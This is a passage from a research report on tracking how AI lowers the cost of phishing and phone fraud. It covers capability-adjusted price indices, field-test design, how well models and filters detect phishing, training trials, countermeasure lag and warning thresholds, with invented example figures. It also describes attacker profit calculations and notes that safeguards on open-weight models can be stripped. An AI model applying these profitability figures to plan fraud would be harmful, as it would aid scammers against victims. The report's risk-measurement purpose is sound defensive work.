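Estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from 7 to over 90 percent, mostly because they hold different things fixed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the posted prices of existing models fell by 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But new models released over that period could do more for a similar price. Adjusted for capability, prices fell by about 40 percent a year, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also adjusts for speed and other features, gives heavily used models more weight, and finds that prices fell by about 70 percent a year.

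Two other studies instead estimated the cost of reaching a fixed score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did this for tests of science, mathematics and programming. Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

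| What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 7% | Zhu |
| Capability | 40% | Zhu |
| Capability, speed and other features, weighted by use | 70% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
| Test score, among the best-value models | 80–90% (5 to 10 times cheaper) | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Test score, by the cheapest route | 92% (13 times cheaper) | Roodman and Bye |

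We calculated the percentages in the last two rows ourselves. The studies cover different periods. The last row most closely reflects an attacker's position, because a fraudster can switch to whichever model does the job most cheaply.

That rate still doesn't carry over to fraud. None of the tests involved deceiving anyone, and the rate varies greatly with the level of performance. On one science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Nobody has tested whether fraud follows the same pattern. If it does, long conversations should now be getting cheaper faster than emails, which models could already write in 2023.

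Prices also fall in jumps. Half of the fall in Zhu's capability-adjusted price index came in two months, February and September 2025, as new models entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen.

Token prices alone can mislead in either direction. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes a mathematics test on which one model needed 43 million tokens to reach about 27 percent accuracy. Eight months later, a newer model needed 5 million. The total cost fell only threefold, so each token must have cost about three times as much (own calculation). An evaluator who tracked only token prices would have recorded an increase, even though reaching the same accuracy had become cheaper.

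Testing only the newest model causes a similar error. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of any given level of performance falls, so the evaluator also has to test older and smaller models.

### Building the index

The following method borrows from consumer price indices:

1. Choose a basket of attack tasks and keep it fixed.
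2. Set a required success level for each task, such as the rate a human expert achieved in the first round.
3. In each round, find the cheapest way to reach that level with any available model, and record its cost per success.
4. If no model reaches the level, enter what it costs a person to do the task, since an attacker can still hire one.
5. Compare each cost with the first round's and combine the results.

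index = 100 × sum over tasks of (weight × cost per success now ÷ cost per success in the first round)

The required level adjusts for quality. Without it, generic email might have the lowest cost per click in every round, and the series would show no progress in tailoring.

A consumer price index weights each item by what households spend on it. Nobody knows what criminals spend on each type of attack, so reported losses are the most practical substitute. Reported losses give the most weight to long scams such as investment fraud.

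All the costs and weights in this example are invented. Each cost is the least a criminal would have to spend to succeed once, using any available method.

| Task | Weight | Half-year 1 | Half-year 2 | Half-year 3 | Half-year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored email | 20% | $20 | $18 | $16 | $16 |
| Phone call | 20% | $50 | $40 | $25 | $20 |
| Long conversation | 60% | $400 (a person) | $400 (a person) | $160 | $80 |
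| **Index** | | **100** | **94** | **50** | **36** |

For the fourth half-year, the index is 100 × (0.2 × 16/20 + 0.2 × 20/50 + 0.6 × 80/400), or 36. An index based on email alone would be 80, and readers might conclude that costs had changed little. With equal weights, the full index would be 47 (own calculations). The evaluator should also publish the cost of each task so that readers can apply their own weights.

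The basket will eventually need a new task, such as a video call. The evaluator then prices the old and new baskets in the same round, so that the change in the basket isn't mistaken for a change in cost, and continues the series from the old index. If the changeover comes in the fourth half-year, when the index is 36, and the new basket gets 25 percent cheaper in the fifth, the index falls to 27 (own calculation).

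Zhu had this problem when the data source changed. The first version of the study included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. It reported a fall equivalent to 52 percent a year (own calculation), but the median price of the 203 models with prices in both July and August had not changed. Zhu now ends the series in July, which gives the 40 percent figure.

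### Separate lines for different kinds of model

A single lowest cost doesn't show whether safeguards still matter. The evaluator should therefore also keep a line each for open-weight models, commercial models with their safeguards on, and unreleased models. In the invented example, the lines for the long conversation might look like this:

| Model | Half-year 1 | Half-year 2 | Half-year 3 | Half-year 4 |
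|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Not reached | $200 | $90 | $60 |
| Commercial, safeguards on | Not reached | Not reached | $160 | $130 |
| Open-weight | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | $80 |

The unreleased line gives the earliest warning, but only developers can supply it, and they have to estimate a price for a model that is not on sale. It stays out of the main index because criminals can't use these models unless they steal them. The commercial line includes the time and money an attacker loses to refusals and closed accounts, so it can rise when a developer improves its safeguards. The open-weight line will rarely rise by much, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Safeguards on open-weight models also offer little protection because users can remove them, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*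 (2026) notes. Once the open-weight line drops below the commercial one, as in the fourth half-year, stricter commercial safeguards no longer raise the attacker's lowest cost.

How long that takes depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI found that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. On cyber tasks, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in an analysis that Semafor reported in August.

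These estimates may understate the gaps. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months could be closer to eight. None of these figures concerns social engineering, so an evaluator can use them to plan the first few rounds and should then rely on the gap between the lines.

### What breaks the series

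Recipients may grow warier, which raises the cost per success even if the models have not changed. To measure this, the evaluator can include the same reference message in every field test. Suppose its success rate fell by a fifth between the third and fourth half-years of the example. If people had stayed as trusting, a tailored email would have cost $12.80 per success instead of $16 (own calculation), so the flat figure would hide an improvement in the models. The $16 is still worth reporting alongside the adjusted figure, because it is what an attacker pays. The reference message also becomes less effective as people and spam filters learn to recognize it, so replacing it also requires a round that tests the old and new messages together.

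Providers can change their prices suddenly. In August 2026, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. A cut of that size in the four-cent model fee would lower the cost of the 8.75-cent email by 37 percent (own calculation). The index should include price cuts because attackers pay less too. But a price cut doesn't change what models can do, so the evaluator should store token counts and prices separately and also calculate each round's costs at the previous round's prices.

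If the test leaks into training data, a cheap model may appear to reach the required level when it doesn't. Zhu found signs consistent with leakage in six of the nine main benchmarks that could be checked. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59 to 32 percent under one method of handling measurement error (own calculation from the published rates). The change was smaller under Zhu's main method and could be due to chance.

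A cheap test of social engineering could have the same problem. It may rank models correctly but still misjudge which of them reach the required success rate, and the index depends on knowing which ones do. After each field test, the evaluator should check which score on the cheap test corresponds to the required success rate among real people.

Evaluators also get better at instructing models. To separate this effect from improvements in the models, they can rerun the previous round's model with the new instructions. In an invented example, a success costs $40 with the old model and old instructions, $30 with the old model and new instructions, and $15 with the new model and new instructions. Better instructions cut the cost by a quarter, and the new model halved what remained. Providers withdraw old commercial models, so each round should include at least one open-weight model, and evaluators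 should save a copy of it.

### How often to rerun the tests

| Work | When |
|---|---|
| Recalculate costs at current prices | Every month |
| Cheap tests | After each major release or new low-cost model, and at least every three months |
| Email field test | Every six months |
| Field tests of phone calls and long conversations | Every year |
| Human expert baseline and review of the basket | Every two years, with an overlapping round |

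The cheap tests follow model releases because the price of capability tends to drop then. Testing email only once a year would be too slow. At the average rate that Roodman and Bye found, the price of a given result falls by 72 percent in six months (own calculation), and an open-weight model could match a new commercial one between two yearly tests. Tests of long conversations can be less frequent because each participant needs about a week of supervision.

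A half-yearly email test could have three groups: the reference message, the best-value open-weight model and the best-value commercial one. With 3,900 recipients per group, the test would need 11,700 people, who could come from several employers. If about 2 percent enter a password, as in Fortra's data, each group would produce around 78 successes. Chance alone could then explain a fall of up to about 27 percent in a model's cost per success between two rounds. With 1,350 recipients per group, it could explain a fall of up to about 41 percent (own calculations). Each round should use different people where possible, since people who have already been tested may be more careful the next time.

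Between field tests, the evaluator can combine the last measured success rate with current costs, but should mark the result as an estimate. An index built this way can show when attacks get cheaper, but not when they become more convincing. Zhu's series had a similar limitation. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had measured how many tokens each model uses per task only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to apply those numbers to every earlier month, so the series could not show any change in a model's token use.

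## Measuring whether defences keep up

Cheaper attacks do more harm only if defenses fail to improve as fast. Suppose the cost of a message halves, but a mail filter that used to let through 20 percent of such messages now lets through 10 percent. Each success then costs the attacker as much as before. Three shares, besides the price of a message, determine what a success costs:

cost per success = cost per message ÷ (share past the filter × share of recipients who fall for it × share of those that nobody stops afterward)

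An evaluator therefore has to track defences as well as attacks. A single defence score would not show which part had weakened, so it is better to track six series over time.

| Series | What to record | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter catch rate | Share of test attacks stopped before the inbox | Test emails that lack the malicious links real ones carry |
| False alarms | Share of legitimate messages flagged | Too few legitimate messages in the test |
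| Reporting speed | Time to the first report, and to removal from other inboxes | Test messages that are easier to spot than real ones |
| Effect of training | Difference between trained and untrained people | No untrained group |
| Account protection | Share of accounts that a stolen password can't open | Counting accounts that offer protection but don't require it |
| Payments stopped | Share of stolen money that banks block or recover | Fraud that nobody reports |

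### How well models detect phishing

Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones were, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 50 as the cutoff, it caught 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. The same model had written the 51 automated emails in the team's field test. Those emails fooled more than half of their recipients, but the model caught all of them.

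All ten misses were ordinary phishing emails, of which Claude caught only 81 percent (own calculation). AI had written 301 of the 363 emails, so the average detection rate is a poor guide to an inbox where ordinary phishing is more common. Detection also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o caught 15 percent of the 51 field-test emails and flagged two of the 18 legitimate ones.

Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to measure the false alarm rate. With no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 15 percent (own calculation, 95 percent upper limit). At that rate, someone who gets 50 legitimate emails a day would lose seven or eight of them. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 legitimate emails with no false alarms (own calculation).

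A newer test had 3,911 legitimate emails. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared two ways of setting the cutoff, both aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The usual way is to tune it on a mixed sample of good and bad emails. The alternative uses 2,000 emails known to be legitimate, and flags a new email only if very few of them look as suspicious:

rank = (1 + number of known legitimate emails rated at least as suspicious) ÷ (number of known legitimate emails + 1)

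With 2,000 known emails and a 1 percent false-alarm target, the system flags a new email if no more than 19 of the known emails score at least as high as it does (own calculation). This keeps false alarms within the target on average if future legitimate mail resembles the sample. The table applies the measured rates to a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 500 are phishing (own calculations).

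| Model and cutoff | Phishing caught | Phishing missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, usual | 469 | 31 | 1,980 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alternative | 438 | 62 | 396 | 52% |
| GPT-4o, usual | 444 | 56 | 743 | 37% |
| GPT-4o, alternative | 282 | 218 | 50 | 85% |

For Claude, the alternative cutoff removes four-fifths of the false alarms but doubles the number of missed attacks, so reporting only the catch rate or only the false alarms would be misleading. It is also unclear how far the numbers overstate or understate Claude's ability to detect phishing, because 71 percent of the "phishing" in the test was ordinary spam.

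BERT, a much smaller model, did better than either. After training on similar emails, it caught 99.5 percent of fraudulent emails with 0.6 percent false alarms. But the legitimate and fraudulent emails came from different public collections, which a simple program could tell apart 97.7 percent of the time, so BERT may have learned to recognize the collection instead of the fraud.

The instructions given to a model can affect how well it filters phishing more than the choice of model does. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 invented emails under ten sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through from under 1 percent to 97 percent of the phishing, depending only on the instructions. Across all the models, those given the most cautious instructions let through 7 percent of the phishing but blocked 57 percent of the legitimate email.

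Instructions built around a single warning sign did much better on these emails. But with those instructions, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 percent and Grok 4.1 blocked 89 percent of a separate set of legitimate emails that showed the same sign. The instructions also caught far fewer of the attacks that lacked it. A catch rate therefore depends on the model, its instructions and the emails tested, so *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a comparison on 1,500 emails, presents its scores as baselines for one set of instructions, not as the best the models can do.

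Filters in everyday use did far worse than these detectors. The commercial filter at the university in Braunschweig flagged 1 of 3,949 test emails, and no filter blocked any of the AI-written emails in the Harvard-led field test. Both results probably understate how well the filters work, because test emails link to harmless pages, which leaves filters that look for dangerous links with nothing to find. An evaluator can run each round's messages through both the filters organizations use and the best available detector to measure how much available protection defenders are not using.

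### What screening costs

Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus. Defenders have to screen legitimate mail too, so if 1 percent of email is phishing, screening costs $0.34 to $0.89 per phishing email, against about $0.05 to send one (own calculation). The defender appears to pay 7 to 18 times as much as the attacker.

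This comparison is misleading because the attacker's five cents exclude labor and the cost of building the tool. The defender's bill also depends on the total amount of mail and barely rises with the number of attacks. If phishing grew to 5 percent of email, attackers would pay five times as much in total, while the defender's cost per phishing email would fall to between $0.07 and $0.18 (own calculation).

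Defenders can also use a cheaper filter to handle the obvious cases first. UC San Diego Health, a hospital group with about 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them at its gateway, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). Screening the other half with these models would cost about $50,000 to $134,000 a month, or $2 to $6 per employee (own calculation).

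Whether that is worth paying depends on the losses it prevents. Screening pays for itself if phishing makes up at least this share of the mail:

break-even share = cost of screening one email ÷ (share of phishing caught × expected loss per phishing email)

Heiding and colleagues put the break-even share at 0.69 to 2.56 percent, depending on the model, for the lowest of their three conversion rates. These figures appear to assume that every recipient clicks. For example, the published 1.12 percent for Claude Opus matches $0.00894 ÷ (0.976 × $136 × 0.006), where $136 is the payoff and 0.006 the conversion rate. The table adds the click rates from the two field tests and keeps the detection rate measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (own calculations).

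| Click rate | 7.9% of clicks convert | 2.35% convert | 0.6% convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.8% (Harvard-led) | 0.16% | 0.53% | 2.1% |
| 10.4% (Braunschweig) | 0.82% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

If 1 percent of email is phishing, screening with Claude Opus saves more than it costs in three of the six cases. This estimate counts only what the thief gains as a loss. A company also has to investigate and repair the damage, which makes screening more worthwhile.

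False alarms add to the cost of detection and can cost more than the model itself. If an employee on the average American wage spends five minutes on each false alarm, a false-alarm rate of 0.8 percent adds about $23 per 1,000 emails, more than twice the highest model fee (own calculation; the five-minute figure is invented). A detector with fewer false alarms could therefore save defenders more than one with a lower fee.

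### Whether training helps

Many employers rely on training to help staff resist the phishing emails that filters miss. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employer randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to none, and sent simulated phishing emails every month for eight months. People who clicked a link in these emails saw a training page, or an error message if they were in the untrained group.

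The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The untrained group averaged 13.8 percent across the ten emails, so training raised an attacker's cost per click by about 14 percent (own calculations). Click rates varied far more by email, from 1.6 to 31 percent in the untrained group. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

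The effect was small partly because only about a tenth of people clicked on a typical email, so most never saw the training. Those who did see it ended over half of the sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24 percent of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other large trials are no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and others, in which trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. Litvak cites a trial of 12,511 employees by Rozema and Davis that found no significant effect of training.

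Studies that follow trained staff over time often report much better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies and found that the rate of unsafe actions fell from 8.5 to 4.2 percent within six months. Employees who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70 percent less likely to repeat the mistake.

But a fall over time can also come from easier test emails. People selected because they failed once will tend to do better the next time, even if they learn nothing. The randomized trials avoid both problems, so they deserve more weight. They do not rule out that a better program, or one that people actually complete, would help more.

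Employers' own records have a further bias, because the people who click are the ones who get trained. For example, after adjusting for lasting differences between people, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* attributes only 1.4 to 7.1 points of the 11-point gap in repeat clicking, mentioned earlier, to the click and the training page that followed. The adjusted figures still suggest that the experience made people slightly more likely to click again, but this is uncertain without random assignment.

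An evaluator who wants to track the effect of training reliably over time should keep a randomly chosen group untrained. Detecting a 1.7 percentage point effect with a single test email takes about 6,100 people per group (own calculation), so most employers would have to pool their results.

### Reporting and protection after the click

Reporting a phishing email can protect colleagues who have not yet opened it. At the 5.6 percent reporting rate in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, an email to 50 people has a 94 percent chance of being reported at least once (own calculation, assuming people act independently). That report may still come too late, so the evaluator should record when the first report arrives, when the security team removes the message from other inboxes, and what share of clicks came before the removal. If half of all clicks come in the first hour and the security team takes an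 hour to remove the message, reporting can prevent at most half of all clicks.

Tailoring weakens this defence. When every recipient gets a different email, a report on one may not help the security team find the others, so the evaluator should separately measure how long tailored messages take to remove.

Czybik and colleagues recommend technical safeguards that limit the damage when someone makes a mistake. Phishing-resistant login is one example. With a passkey or a hardware security key, the user's device holds a secret for each website and uses it only at that website's true address. A fake login page can capture a password and a texted code if the victim types them in, but it can't get anything reusable from a passkey or security key. The protection fails if the account still accepts a weaker method, if an attacker persuades a help desk to reset it, or if malware takes over a session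 after login.

If 80 percent of accounts accept only phishing-resistant login, and the attacker can't tell which, each stolen account costs the attacker five times as much. At 95 percent, it costs 20 times as much (own calculations, assuming the protection always works). Even with imperfect protection, the increase would still be far larger than the 14 percent from training.

Secure login does not protect victims who log in and send the money themselves, but a bank can still delay the payment, check it or ask the customer to confirm it. In the profit model described earlier, an automated email brings in 33 cents and costs 8.75 cents, assuming the Braunschweig click rate and the middle conversion rate. To eliminate the profit, banks would have to stop 74 percent of the money that now gets through, or 95 percent with the Harvard-led click rate (own calculations).

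Delaying a payment helps only if somebody discovers the fraud during the delay. The victim of a false invoice may discover it with one phone call, while the victim of a romance scam may believe the story just as firmly the next day. Evaluators therefore need to report payment results separately for each type of fraud, and should include how many genuine payments the bank held up. They will have to get these figures from banks and employers.

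### A model of attack and defense spending

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of how attackers' and defenders' spending interacts. An attacker spends A to steal something worth V, and a defender spends D to protect it. The probability that the attack succeeds, p, rises with A and falls with D.

attacker's expected gain = p × V − A

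defender's expected result = −p × V − D

The attack is worth making if p is greater than A ÷ V. Guo and colleagues assume that the defender would lose everything without defence, so defence is worth paying for if p is less than 1 − D ÷ V. They expect that with AI, at least at first, an extra dollar spent on attack will raise p by more than an extra dollar spent on defence lowers it. If both sides then increase their spending equally, more attacks succeed. In the extreme case, defenders give up protections that no longer repay their cost.

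The assumption of total loss does not suit phishing, where most emails fail even without a special defense. A better condition compares success with and without the defense:

(success rate without the defense − success rate with it) × V > D

With a $136 payoff, the Braunschweig click rate and the middle conversion rate, a phishing email causes an expected loss of 33 cents. Screening with Claude Opus costs 89 cents per phishing email and prevents about 32 cents of that loss. It would still meet the original condition, since D is tiny compared with V, but not the corrected one (own calculations). Yet if the detector worked as well in practice as in the test, it would also make the attack unprofitable, so a defender who counts only their own savings may reject a defense that would benefit everyone.

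Guo and colleagues expect attackers to benefit first, for three main reasons. Tools built for defence often help attackers too. Attackers can try again after a failure, whereas a defender's false alarm disrupts work and a single missed attack can let an intruder in. Defenders are also slow to deploy improvements, with hospitals taking an average of 471 days to install software fixes. Heiding and colleagues similarly expect organizations to need new infrastructure and policies, as well as users' trust, before they can deploy AI detection.

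Guo and colleagues also expect the balance to shift toward defenders in the long run. Large organizations have more computing power and expertise than most criminals, developers can give defenders early access to new models, and better-designed systems have fewer weaknesses.

There are reasons to expect that shift sooner for social engineering. Much of the argument that defense is slow concerns software flaws, and a mail provider can update its filter for millions of people far faster than a hospital can patch its equipment. Each theft by fraud also has to get past the filter, the victim, the login and the bank, and the defender needs to stop it only once, so the claim that attackers need only one success is less true of fraud. But smaller employers may not buy the better filter, and people outside any organization have no security team. The model doesn't establish which side will gain first,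 because its main assumption about the two sides' returns still needs to be measured.

### Measuring countermeasure lag

Countermeasure lag is the time between a fall in attack cost, or a rise in attack success, and the defensive change that cancels it. It starts when attackers can first use the cheaper method, for example when a model is released or its price is cut. It ends when each successful attack again costs at least as much as it did before, against the defences people actually use rather than ones that have only been announced or tested in a laboratory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise its own phishing emails as soon as it could write them, so nearly all of the lag for that attack is the time it takes to deploy detection.

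To check whether a new defense caused the recovery, the evaluator can test the old and new attacks against the old and new defenses. The costs per success below are invented.

| | Old defenses | New defenses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old attack** | $20 | $35 |
| **New attack** | $12 | $21 |

The new attack cut the cost by 40 percent, from $20 to $12, and the new defences raised it by 75 percent, to $21. Without the old defences for comparison, that rise might only mean that recipients had grown warier. The evaluator can keep a copy of the old filter settings and rerun them on the new messages.

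Tests every six months give only a range for the lag. Suppose the cost is normal in month 0, low in months 6 and 12, and normal again in month 18. The fall came between months 0 and 6, and the recovery between months 12 and 18, so the lag was between 6 and 18 months. Records of releases and deployments can narrow the range. If the responsible model came out in month 4 and the new filter went into service in month 15, the lag was 11 months. Each cost estimate has a margin of error, so the evaluator should repeat any test with a surprising result before settling on either date.

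Defenses usually spread gradually, which makes the end harder to date. A fall in attack cost is canceled once

share of targets protected × share of attacks the protection stops ≥ percentage fall in cost

To match the 40 percent fall above, a protection that stops 80 percent of attacks has to reach half of the targets (own calculation). The evaluator can then use deployment records to find the date when it reached half, which is when the lag ended. Large and small organizations need separate dates, because an average could show that the lag had ended while small firms were still exposed.

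Some lags will not have ended when the evaluator reports them, and leaving them out makes defenders look faster than they are. If two lags lasted 4 and 6 months and a third has already lasted 14, the finished ones average 5 months, but all three will average at least 8 (own calculation). Each channel also needs its own start and end dates, because attackers can switch channels. If better email filters push criminals toward phone calls, the email lag has ended and a new one may have begun.

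## Setting a warning threshold and checking it against real misuse

A warning is useful only if defenders can finish responding before an attack becomes profitable for criminals. To set a threshold, an evaluator therefore needs to know what a successful attack earns, how fast its cost is falling and how long defenders take to act.

### From break-even point to threshold

The procedure has six steps:

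1. Choose one type of attack and one group of targets. A scam that loses money on people with small savings may have paid for years against company directors.
2. Track the cost per success against defended recipients, counting only attacks that get past the filter, the person, the login and the bank.
3. Estimate the break-even point, which is what one success brings in after the attacker has paid whoever moves the money.
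4. Set the threshold far enough above the break-even point to give defenders time.
5. Choose a second measure that must confirm the first before anyone takes an expensive step.
6. Write down who will act, what they will do and by when.

The cost index can't replace the second step because it doesn't show whether an attack is profitable. The index falls by the same amount whether the cost per successful attack drops from $4,000 to $2,000 or from $400 to $200. If a successful attack brings in $300, only the second drop makes it profitable.

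If the cost falls at a steady rate, the threshold follows from the time defenders need:

threshold = break-even cost × 2^(months defenders need ÷ months in which the cost halves)

It is probably too late to set a warning threshold for tailored email to office staff. In the Braunschweig figures, an automated click already costs far less than it is worth, at least before counting the costs of tool building and checking. Thresholds make more sense for attacks that aren't profitable yet, or for groups that are unprofitable to attack only because of their defenses.

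In an example with invented numbers, automated phone calls persuade employees of small firms to pay a false invoice. Each call costs $12, a twentieth of employees agree to pay, and the bank stops half of the payments, so each success costs $12 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5), or $480. The average payment is $400, and the people who move the money keep half, so the attacker breaks even at a cost of $200 per success. The attack currently loses money, but its cost halves every year.

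In the worst case, the cost crosses the threshold just after a test. Defenders then wait six months for the next test, one month for the analysis and two for confirmation, and banks and firms need another six to change how they check payments. That makes 15 months, so the threshold is $200 × 2^(15/12), or about $480, which the attack's cost has just reached.

### False alarms and misses

If the evaluator places 1,600 test calls and 80 employees agree to pay, the cost estimate has a standard error of about 11 percent from chance alone. The estimate will therefore sometimes fall below $480 when the true cost is $550, or above $480 when the true cost is $400.

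The table shows the expected results of 100 tests, 80 with a true cost of $550 and 20 with a true cost of $400. The second measure is assumed to give a false alarm in 10 percent of the first group and to miss 20 percent of the second, with errors unrelated to those of the cost test (own calculations).

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms | Correct alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are correct |
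|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost test alone | 9 | 19 | 1 | 69% |
| Second measure alone | 8 | 16 | 4 | 67% |
| Either one | 16 | 20 | 0 | 56% |
| Both | 1 | 15 | 5 | 95% |

Requiring both measures removes nearly all the false alarms but misses a quarter of the real crossings. Smaller tests are less reliable. With 500 calls instead of 1,600, the cost test alone would give about 19 false alarms and miss three or four crossings (own calculation).

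The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated testing. If the true cost stayed at $550 for five years of half-yearly tests, the cost test alone would have a 68 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and the two measures together would have a 10 percent chance (own calculations). An organization that has responded to one false alarm may ignore the next warning, so the evaluator should give these odds to the people who will have to act.

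The sensible compromise is to require stronger evidence for more expensive responses. A low estimate of attack costs is enough to justify preparations that are easy to reverse, but expensive changes should wait for confirmation.

| Signal | Who acts | What they do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost test below $480 | The evaluator | Obtains the second measure | 2 months |
| Cost test below $480 | The banks | Draft new payment checks and estimate their cost | 2 months |
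| Both measures | The banks | Hold first payments to new accounts for a day | 6 months |
| Both measures | The firms | Confirm new payment details by calling a number already on file | 6 months |
| Cost above $480 in two later tests | The banks | Decide whether to lift the hold | Next review |

The second measure must be open to different errors from the first. If another evaluator repeated the test with different employees and a different set-up, the repeat would expose faults in the original test, but it would not show whether criminals use the capability. For that, the evaluator needs signs of real use, such as automated voices in recordings of fraudulent calls. These signs can appear before the attack becomes profitable against small firms, because criminals will probably try it on richer ones first. Losses among small firms come too late to confirm an early warning.

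### Whether the warning leaves enough time

The lead time is how long the cost takes to fall from the threshold to the break-even point:

lead time = months in which the cost halves × log₂(threshold ÷ break-even cost)

In the example, this is 12 × log₂(480 ÷ 200), or 15.2 months, barely more than the 15 that defenders need. If the second measure misses the change the first time, the response has to wait for the next round and takes 21 months. By then a success costs about $143, and the attack has been profitable for almost six months. Testing phone calls once a year instead of twice would cause the same delay. The threshold would have to be about $670 to allow for either delay (own calculations).

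A higher threshold gives defenders more time to respond, but it also means acting against attacks that are further from being profitable and may never become so. If costs fell 13-fold a year, the rate that Roodman and Bye found, a 15-month response would require a threshold of about $4,900, nearly 25 times the break-even point. Nobody would tighten payment checks on that evidence, but a three-month response would lower the threshold to $380 (own calculations). When costs fall quickly, defenders gain more from having a response ready than from an earlier warning.

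### Whether an alarm in 2023 would have been right

We can roughly test this idea against the record. Suppose an evaluator at the start of 2023 had planned to issue a warning once a tailored phishing email cost less than a tenth of what it cost to write by hand. That threshold is about 13 cents at the global wage used earlier. Hazell's messages cost at most a few cents each, so the evaluator would have issued the warning that year.

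But Hazell sent no messages, so this alarm could only have used cost per message. An alarm based on cost per success would not have been possible until the Harvard-led field test in 2024. In that test, an automated click cost about nine cents including sending, and was worth 82 cents even at the lowest conversion rate (own calculations, excluding tool building and checking).

The predicted wave of phishing does not appear in American complaints. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), complaints of phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, a drop of 36 percent over the two years. This percentage and the changes and shares below are own calculations from the FBI's figures. Other kinds of social engineering grew.

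| Type of fraud | Change in complaints, 2023–2025 | Change in losses, 2023–2025 | Share of 2025 losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | +15% | +3% | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | +30% | +42% | 2.0% |
| Investment | +84% | +89% | 7.3% |
| Government impersonation | +128% | +102% | 0.9% |

Fraud was growing before criminals had language models, so the models may not explain this growth, even though the frauds that grew most depend on conversation. Total losses reported to the FBI rose 2.5-fold from 2020 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. From 2023 to 2025, losses rose 1.7-fold (own calculations).

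The count of AI-related losses can't answer the question either. It has no earlier year for comparison, and the FBI applies the label to any complaint that contains a reference to AI. The count may therefore include people who lost money to an ordinary swindler selling a fake "AI trading" program. The FBI reported $632 million in AI-related investment losses, compared with more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and interprets the gap as a sign that many victims don't recognize AI's part in the scam. That is plausible, but the gap could also exist because most of these scams used no AI.

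Complaints are also an uneven measure of attacks. While total phishing complaints fell, those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, almost 17-fold (own calculation). Who reports and how complaints are recorded probably explain part of such a large change in one age group. Some victims also report late or never. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent did not know they were being defrauded.

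On this evidence, an evaluator who raised the alarm in 2023 and predicted a surge in phishing within two years would have been right about the cost of messages but wrong about the surge. Someone who had predicted only that criminals would take up language models would have been early. The second measure would have helped, because the low message cost would have justified preparations, but without signs of widespread use in 2023 nobody would have moved on to the expensive steps. This is only one case, judged with hindsight.

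A warning should include a deadline for the predicted harm to appear. Without one, the warning can never be proven false, because the harm could always come later. Before the first test, the evaluator should state which figure they expect to change and by when. For example, they might predict that banks will record twice as many automated fraud calls within 18 months.

### The objection that attackers may not care

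Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make the main argument against relying on tests like these. They argue that a capability does harm only if criminals adopt it and it removes something that was holding them back, and that most evaluations measure neither. One of their main examples is phishing, where the FBI recorded no notable rise in 2023 even though language models make the emails cheaper, easier to write and perhaps harder to filter.

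A second set of figures, from the industry group APWG, shows phishing rising gradually until March 2023 and then dropping suddenly. APWG attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. Attacks then stayed roughly level. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reason that if losing free domain names affected phishing more than gaining access to language models did, writing emails was probably not the bottleneck.

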